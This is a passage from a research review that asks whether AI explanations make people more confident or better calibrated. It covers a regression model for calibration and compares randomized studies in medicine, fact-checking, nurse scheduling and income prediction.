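Faster answers suggest practice if accuracy holds steady or rises, and less effort if it falls. If someone rates their confidence "3" on eight of the first 20 cases and 18 of the last 20, their later ratings carry little information about which answers are right.

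In the ultrasound study, the six clinicians who gave mostly 3s in stage 3 had done so from the start, which shows why late ratings need to be compared with early ones. The clinicians also don't seem to have rushed at the end, since they took 17.2 seconds per image in stage 2 and 19.6 in stage 3, a difference that was not significant.

Routine data cleaning can miss fatigue. Marusich and colleagues excluded 145 answers that took far longer than that participant's average. This removes answers from people who left their desks for a moment, but not from people who had started clicking without reading.

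Readers can also improve with practice and then tire within a single session. AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiology interpretation performance may slip late in sessions* describes data in which readers found a growing share of abnormalities at first, then leveled off, then got worse. A straight line fitted to such data might be flat, leading a researcher to conclude wrongly that nothing had changed. The largest late decline was in a study with 100 chest CT scans, each made up of many images, and limited time per case. Readers showed no such decline on shorter sets of 27 to 50 mammograms.

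Long-running work doesn't always cause fatigue. Diagnostic Imaging's *Effect of Order of Readings on Breast Cancer Detection Rate* reports that researchers looked for a loss of vigilance in a randomized trial with 360 mammogram readers. They found that the order of readings made no difference to how many cancers the readers detected.

Rest between sessions is the best way to separate fatigue from practice, because a tired person should recover by the next day but keep most of the benefit of practice. Researchers can therefore record both the session number and each case's position within the session. If confidence drops toward the end of every session and recovers at the start of the next, fatigue is a likely cause. A steady rise from one session to the next looks more like practice.

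### A model for calibration

A good design shows what caused a rise in average confidence. To find out whether explanations helped people judge when to be sure, researchers also have to relate confidence to right answers. One way is a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds that an answer is right:

log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁C + β₂X + β₃S + β₄(C × X) + β₅(C × S) + uᵢ + vⱼ

P is the probability that person i is right about case j. C is the person's confidence on that case, minus their own average over the whole study. X is 1 if they saw an explanation and 0 if they saw only a prediction. S is the session, counted from 0. The coefficients have these meanings:

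- β₀ is the log-odds of a right answer at a person's usual confidence, in the first session and without explanations.
- β₁ is how much the log-odds rise with each extra point of confidence under those conditions. A value of 0 means that confidence carries no information about which answers are right.
- β₂ is the difference that explanations make to accuracy at the same level of confidence. If explanations raise every rating but leave accuracy unchanged, β₂ will be negative, because a given rating now goes with fewer right answers.
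- β₃ is the same difference for each additional session. It will be negative if repetition alone inflates ratings.
- β₄ is the change in the slope of confidence when people see explanations. A positive value means that confidence has become a better guide to which answers are right.
- β₅ is the change in that slope with each session. Practice could make it positive, and fatigue could make it negative.
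- uᵢ and vⱼ allow for the fact that some people are more accurate than others and some cases are easier than others.

Suppose β₀ is 0.85 and β₁ is 0.4. The table shows the share of right answers at three levels of confidence in the first session, along with two effects that explanations might have.

| | One point below usual | Usual confidence | One point above usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 61% | 70% | 78% |
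| Explanations improve discrimination (β₄ = 0.3) | 54% | 70% | 82% |
| Explanations inflate ratings (β₂ = −0.3) | 54% | 63% | 72% |

If explanations teach people when to be sure, β₄ should be positive. If they only reassure people, β₄ should be about 0 and β₂ should be negative. If practice causes either change, the effect should appear in β₅ or β₃ instead.

However, regression cannot separate the effect of explanations from the effect of session in a fixed-order study. If everyone sees predictions in session 0 and explanations in session 1, X and S are always equal, so the researcher can estimate only the sums β₂ + β₃ and β₄ + β₅, not the individual coefficients. Counterbalancing the order or adding a repeat-only group solves this because X and S are then no longer always equal.

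Many researchers treat confidence as the outcome and test whether explanations or repeated sessions predict it. This is the right way to find out whether explanations make people more confident, but it can't show whether they became more confident in the answers that were correct.

With ratings from 1 to 5, the regression still can't show whether people are overconfident. If people state probabilities instead, researchers can use the log-odds of the stated probability, without subtracting the person's average, in a simpler model:

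log(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × log(f / (1 − f))

Here f is the stated probability. Perfect calibration means that a is 0 and b is 1. If a is 0 and b is 0.5, people who say they are 90% sure are right only 75% of the time.

The case effects, vⱼ, prevent a run of easy cases in one condition from looking like a benefit of explanations. But recognizing that a case is hard is part of knowing when to be sure, and vⱼ can remove some of that skill from β₁ and β₄. If every case appears equally often in every condition, researchers can fit the model with and without case effects and report both results.

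Explanations may also help some people more than others, as seems to have happened among the ten clinicians. The model should then let the slopes vary from person to person. Otherwise, a large improvement in a few people will look like firm evidence about everyone.

Marusich and colleagues used a version of this model. They predicted accuracy from confidence, the type of explanation, the prediction task and combinations of these, while allowing for differences in people's overall accuracy. They didn't need a session term to separate explanations from practice, because each person saw only one type of display. Confidence predicted accuracy better when people judged incomes than when they judged students' grades, but they found no evidence that explanations changed this relationship. They call the relationship calibration, though the slope mainly reflects discrimination.

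Detecting a change in the slope takes a lot of data. Suppose ratings vary around a person's average with a standard deviation of 0.6, and people are right about 70% of the time. Researchers would then need about 2,300 answers in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a β₄ of 0.3, even if explanations helped everyone equally. About 36 people could provide these answers by each judging 65 cases with explanations and 65 without. Ten people judging the same number of cases each would give only 650 answers per condition, and the standard error of β₄ would be about 0.2.

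## What randomized comparisons find about predictions and explanations

In studies that avoid a fixed order, people who see explanations have usually been about as confident as people who see only predictions, though most of the studies that found this could have missed a small effect. The main exception is an experiment by Khanna and colleagues, in which randomly assigned explanations made medical students more confident in both correct and incorrect diagnoses.

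### Predictions and advice

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* reports two experiments on planning events, such as a camping trip or an office retreat. In the first, 200 people chose whether to get advice from a GPT-4 model. Those who declined were more confident in their own planning afterward than those who accepted, after controlling for their initial confidence (p = 0.002). Declining may have raised their confidence, or people who decline advice may differ from people who take it.

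In the second experiment, the researchers removed the choice by randomly assigning 146 people to get advice on two of their four events and 154 to plan alone. Before and after each plan, people rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI from 1 to 7.

Advice raised confidence in the AI by about a quarter of a standard deviation for someone with average initial confidence (p < 0.001). The comparison is slightly awkward because people who got no advice had to rate the AI by imagining they had used it.

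The researchers also concluded that advice raised people's confidence in themselves, but their results don't show an average increase (p = 0.999). They based this conclusion on a weaker link between earlier and later confidence among people who got advice (p = 0.042). The table illustrates this weaker link, with confidence measured in standard deviations from the average.

| Self-confidence before planning | Afterward, without advice | Afterward, with advice |
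|---|---|---|
| Low | −1.00 → −0.79 | −1.00 → −0.68 |
| Average | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| High | 1.00 → 0.79 | 1.00 → 0.68 |

Compared with no advice, advice made unsure people a little more confident and confident people a little less so. The first 200 people gave an inconclusive result, so the researchers added 100 more, as they had planned. The pattern is still uncertain, because looking at the data a second time makes a borderline p-value less convincing.

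People who got advice included 55.5% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 43.5% for those who planned alone. But they included fewer of the steps that the researchers had secretly removed from the advice (17.9% compared with 24.7%). Someone who copies a good plan may reasonably feel no surer of their own planning, so these results may not apply to a clinician rating a diagnosis.

An older experiment is closer to that situation. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) had 300 online workers predict either people's incomes or whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. For each task, one group worked alone, one saw an AI's predictions, and one saw predictions with explanations. Everyone judged 50 cases, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and learned the right answer after each case. The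 researchers don't say whether they assigned people to groups at random, but each person saw only one display, so the order of displays can't explain the results.

People who saw only the AI's predictions were more confident than people who had no AI (p < 0.03). The published statistics imply a modest gap of about a third of a standard deviation.

Only some of that extra confidence seems justified. Predictions made people more accurate about incomes but not detectably more accurate about reoffending, yet the researchers found no sign that the effect on confidence differed between the tasks. So a prediction alone may reassure people even when it doesn't make them much more accurate.

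A forecast can also make people less confident when it shows its uncertainty. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, 16 hospital staff looked at AI forecasts of how many nurses a ward would need and how many would be absent. Their average confidence was 5.00 out of 7 when the forecast was a plain line and 3.94 when a shaded band showed its uncertainty (p = 0.006). The researchers randomized the order of the two versions, so practice is unlikely to explain the difference.

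Many of the staff misread the band, so they had not simply become suitably cautious. When the researchers asked which days were most uncertain, people often picked the days when the band was highest rather than widest.

### Adding explanations to predictions

In their experiment, Alufaisan and colleagues explained the AI's predictions with short rules. Each rule listed a few facts about a person that were enough to produce the AI's prediction, almost regardless of the other facts. The researchers expected these rules to make people more confident than predictions alone would, but found no such increase.

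Average confidence with explanations was probably a little lower. It didn't differ significantly from confidence in either of the other groups, but those two groups differed significantly from each other. Since the groups were the same size, the average with explanations must have fallen between the other two.

Marusich and colleagues, several of whom had worked on that experiment, later tested written explanations from GPT-4o, a model now well out of date. Their 320 participants judged either incomes or whether a secondary-school student would pass a course. The model was right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases, depending on the task and the prompt.

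The explanations were neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive, and their text appeared word by word to encourage people to read it. Everyone rated their confidence from 1 to 7 and then learned the right answer. The groups were separate, but the description of the procedure includes no mention of random assignment.

The researchers found no evidence that any explanation style substantially changed the link between confidence and accuracy, though they had predicted that persuasive explanations would weaken it. Accuracy didn't differ significantly either (p = 0.44). But people followed the AI more often with neutral explanations than with predictions alone (p = 0.03), and in an exploratory analysis, much of the increase appeared to come from cases where the AI was wrong.

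The result for confidence is informative but not decisive. Eighty people saw each display and gave about 1,600 answers in total. If explanations had improved discrimination as much as in the regression example above, relative to the spread of people's ratings, the researchers would have had about a two-in-three chance of detecting it. The researchers give no interval for the effect, so readers can't tell how large an improvement the data rule out.

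### Confidence when the advice is wrong

In the fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, average confidence was nearly identical in all three groups (p = 0.652). Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) describe the same experiment in *Show me the evidence*. They randomly assigned people to the groups and showed each person eight claims with a verdict from a small language model, the model's certainty, and two pieces of evidence they could open. Participants then chose either to use the AI's verdict or to do more research, and rated their confidence in that choice from 1 to 7.

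The AI was wrong about half the claims, so the experiment can show whether explanations made people less sure when they should have been.

| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Confidence when the AI was right | 5.81 | 5.80 | 5.86 |
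| Confidence when the AI was wrong | 5.59 | 5.76 | 5.70 |
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

Explanations did not clearly lower users' confidence when the AI's advice was wrong. Confidence was 0.11 points lower with explanations of the verdict and 0.06 points higher with explanations of the uncertainty. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

These figures are also hard to interpret because people rated their confidence in their own choice, not in the claim. When the AI was wrong, most people chose to do more research, and they were right to be sure of that choice. Well-calibrated people would have been confident if they rejected a wrong verdict and unsure if they used it, but the published averages combine the two groups.

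The "no explanation" group saw a sentence repeating the verdict and the certainty score in the space where the other groups saw reasons. People still rated this sentence 4.70 out of 7 for usefulness on average. So the experiment mainly tests whether real reasons add confidence beyond a short text without them. If the mere presence of an explanation reassures people, all three groups may have been reassured.

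Another possibility is that people used explanations in place of evidence. Those who saw explanations opened less of the evidence but were just as confident, and they made the right choice about as often (68% to 70% in every group). An explanation might have reassured people about as much as reading the sources would have, which would leave average confidence equal across groups.

In the second part of the nurse-scheduling study, staff accepted or declined suggested changes to a shift plan, six with explanations and six without, again in random order. Average confidence was 5.75 with explanations and 5.69 without (p = 0.890). The explanations were only a few words long, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and three of the 16 participants never noticed them.

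### When people say that explanations made them surer

People sometimes say that explanations made them more confident even though their confidence ratings barely change. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) observed this in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, a study in which 24 intensive-care clinicians chose treatments for four patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The clinicians had no AI help for one patient and a written AI recommendation for another. For the third, they also saw a chart of the measurements that most influenced the AI, and for the fourth, they also saw a ranking of alternative treatments.

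After each decision, the clinicians rated their confidence in the treatment they had chosen. If they had seen a recommendation, they also rated how it had affected their confidence, from "much less confident" to "much more confident".

On that second question, the clinicians gave the AI 1.08 points more credit out of 7 when they saw the chart than when they saw only the recommendation (p < 0.001). But their confidence in the treatments didn't differ significantly across the four displays (p = 0.11). Sivaraman and colleagues write in their introduction that explanations made clinicians more confident in their own decisions. That claim fits what the clinicians said better than how they rated each decision.

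This study showed the displays in a fixed order, although the order of the patients was random. Getting used to the task would probably have raised clinicians' confidence with the later displays, so it is unlikely to have hidden a rise due to explanations, but fatigue could have. Confidence ratings went up slightly when clinicians saw explanations, and with one patient per display, the study could easily have missed a real increase.

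The two questions differ because clinicians can only say how much an explanation affected their confidence by guessing how sure they would have been without it. They may base their answers partly on how sensible or helpful the explanation seemed.

Explanations can also raise new doubts. The clinicians found cases harder when they saw the ranked alternatives than when they had no AI (p = 0.003). One said the chart of influential measurements made you "try and guess where the recommendations are coming from". A clinician could find some support in an explanation and still be no more confident than before.

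Similarly, the fact-checkers rated explanations of the verdict as more useful than the restated verdict (p = 0.01) but were no more confident in their choices. Asking people what they think of an explanation therefore can't replace comparing their confidence with and without it. This is another reason to be cautious about the ultrasound study, which grouped clinicians by whether they said the explanations had helped.

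### How much the null results rule out

The rise in the last stage of the ultrasound study was 1.5% of the scale's range. The table also gives the differences from two later studies as percentages of scale range, to show whether those studies could have missed a rise of that size. The intervals are approximate, calculated from the published averages and test statistics.

| Explanation compared with none | People | Difference, as % of range | 95% confidence interval |
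|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict explained (Warren and colleagues) | 69 and 69 | −1.3 | −5 to 2 |
| Uncertainty explained (Warren and colleagues) | 70 and 69 | 0 | −3 to 3 |
| Scheduling advice explained | Same 16 | 1.0 | −7 to 9 |

A rise of 1.5% lies inside all three intervals, so neither study contradicts the ultrasound result. The fact-checking experiment is evidence against larger effects. Both of its intervals exclude a rise of 5% of the range, which is what Cohen and colleagues saw after explanations. The tasks were very different, and the extra look at each puzzle may also have contributed to that rise.

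The participants also had few chances to learn from the explanations. Fact-checkers saw eight, the nurse-scheduling staff saw six, and the intensive-care clinicians saw two. People who judged incomes saw more, 20 in one experiment and 50 in the other, and got feedback every time. That is enough to learn a simple cue, such as what a confidence score means, but perhaps not which kinds of written argument tend to accompany mistakes.

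Averages can also hide opposite responses. In the nurse-scheduling study, the test statistic implies that 11 of the 16 staff gave the same rating with and without explanations, and the other five split between higher and lower ratings. Some of the intensive-care clinicians who ignored the AI's recommendations felt better about their decisions when it agreed with them, but more often it disagreed and made them doubt themselves. The event-planning results suggest that advice made unsure people more confident and confident people less so, effects that would offset each other in the average.

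When each person sees only one display, researchers can't observe individual changes, but they can compare how much people's average confidence varies with and without explanations. If explanations raise confidence by half a point for half the people and lower it by half a point for the rest, the group average will stay the same, but the standard deviation of people's averages will increase, for example from 0.6 to about 0.8. The standard deviation of the nurse-scheduling ratings was higher with explanations (1.06) than without them (0.79), but with 16 people, a difference of that size could easily be chance.

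Flat averages count against the strongest form of the reassurance view, but explanations could still reassure people slightly, or only when they are long, fluent and about a subject the reader can't check. The medical students' results fit this weaker form, as does the greater reliance on wrong predictions that Marusich and colleagues found, although reliance is not the same as confidence.

The same averages are almost no help in judging whether explanations teach people when to be sure, because people can learn this without the average changing. The relevant evidence is the link between confidence and accuracy. Experiments so far have found no improvement in that link, but their participants had few cases to learn from, and most weren't experts who could check the reasons.

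If explanations add little to confidence when people have had equal practice, something else must cause much of the rise in confidence in fixed-order studies. Practice is a plausible cause, but these experiments don't test it directly. The people who saw only predictions for 20 or 50 cases could provide a test, because explanations can't have caused any rise in their confidence over the session. Feedback might have caused some of it, so the best comparison would be a similar group that never learned the right answers.
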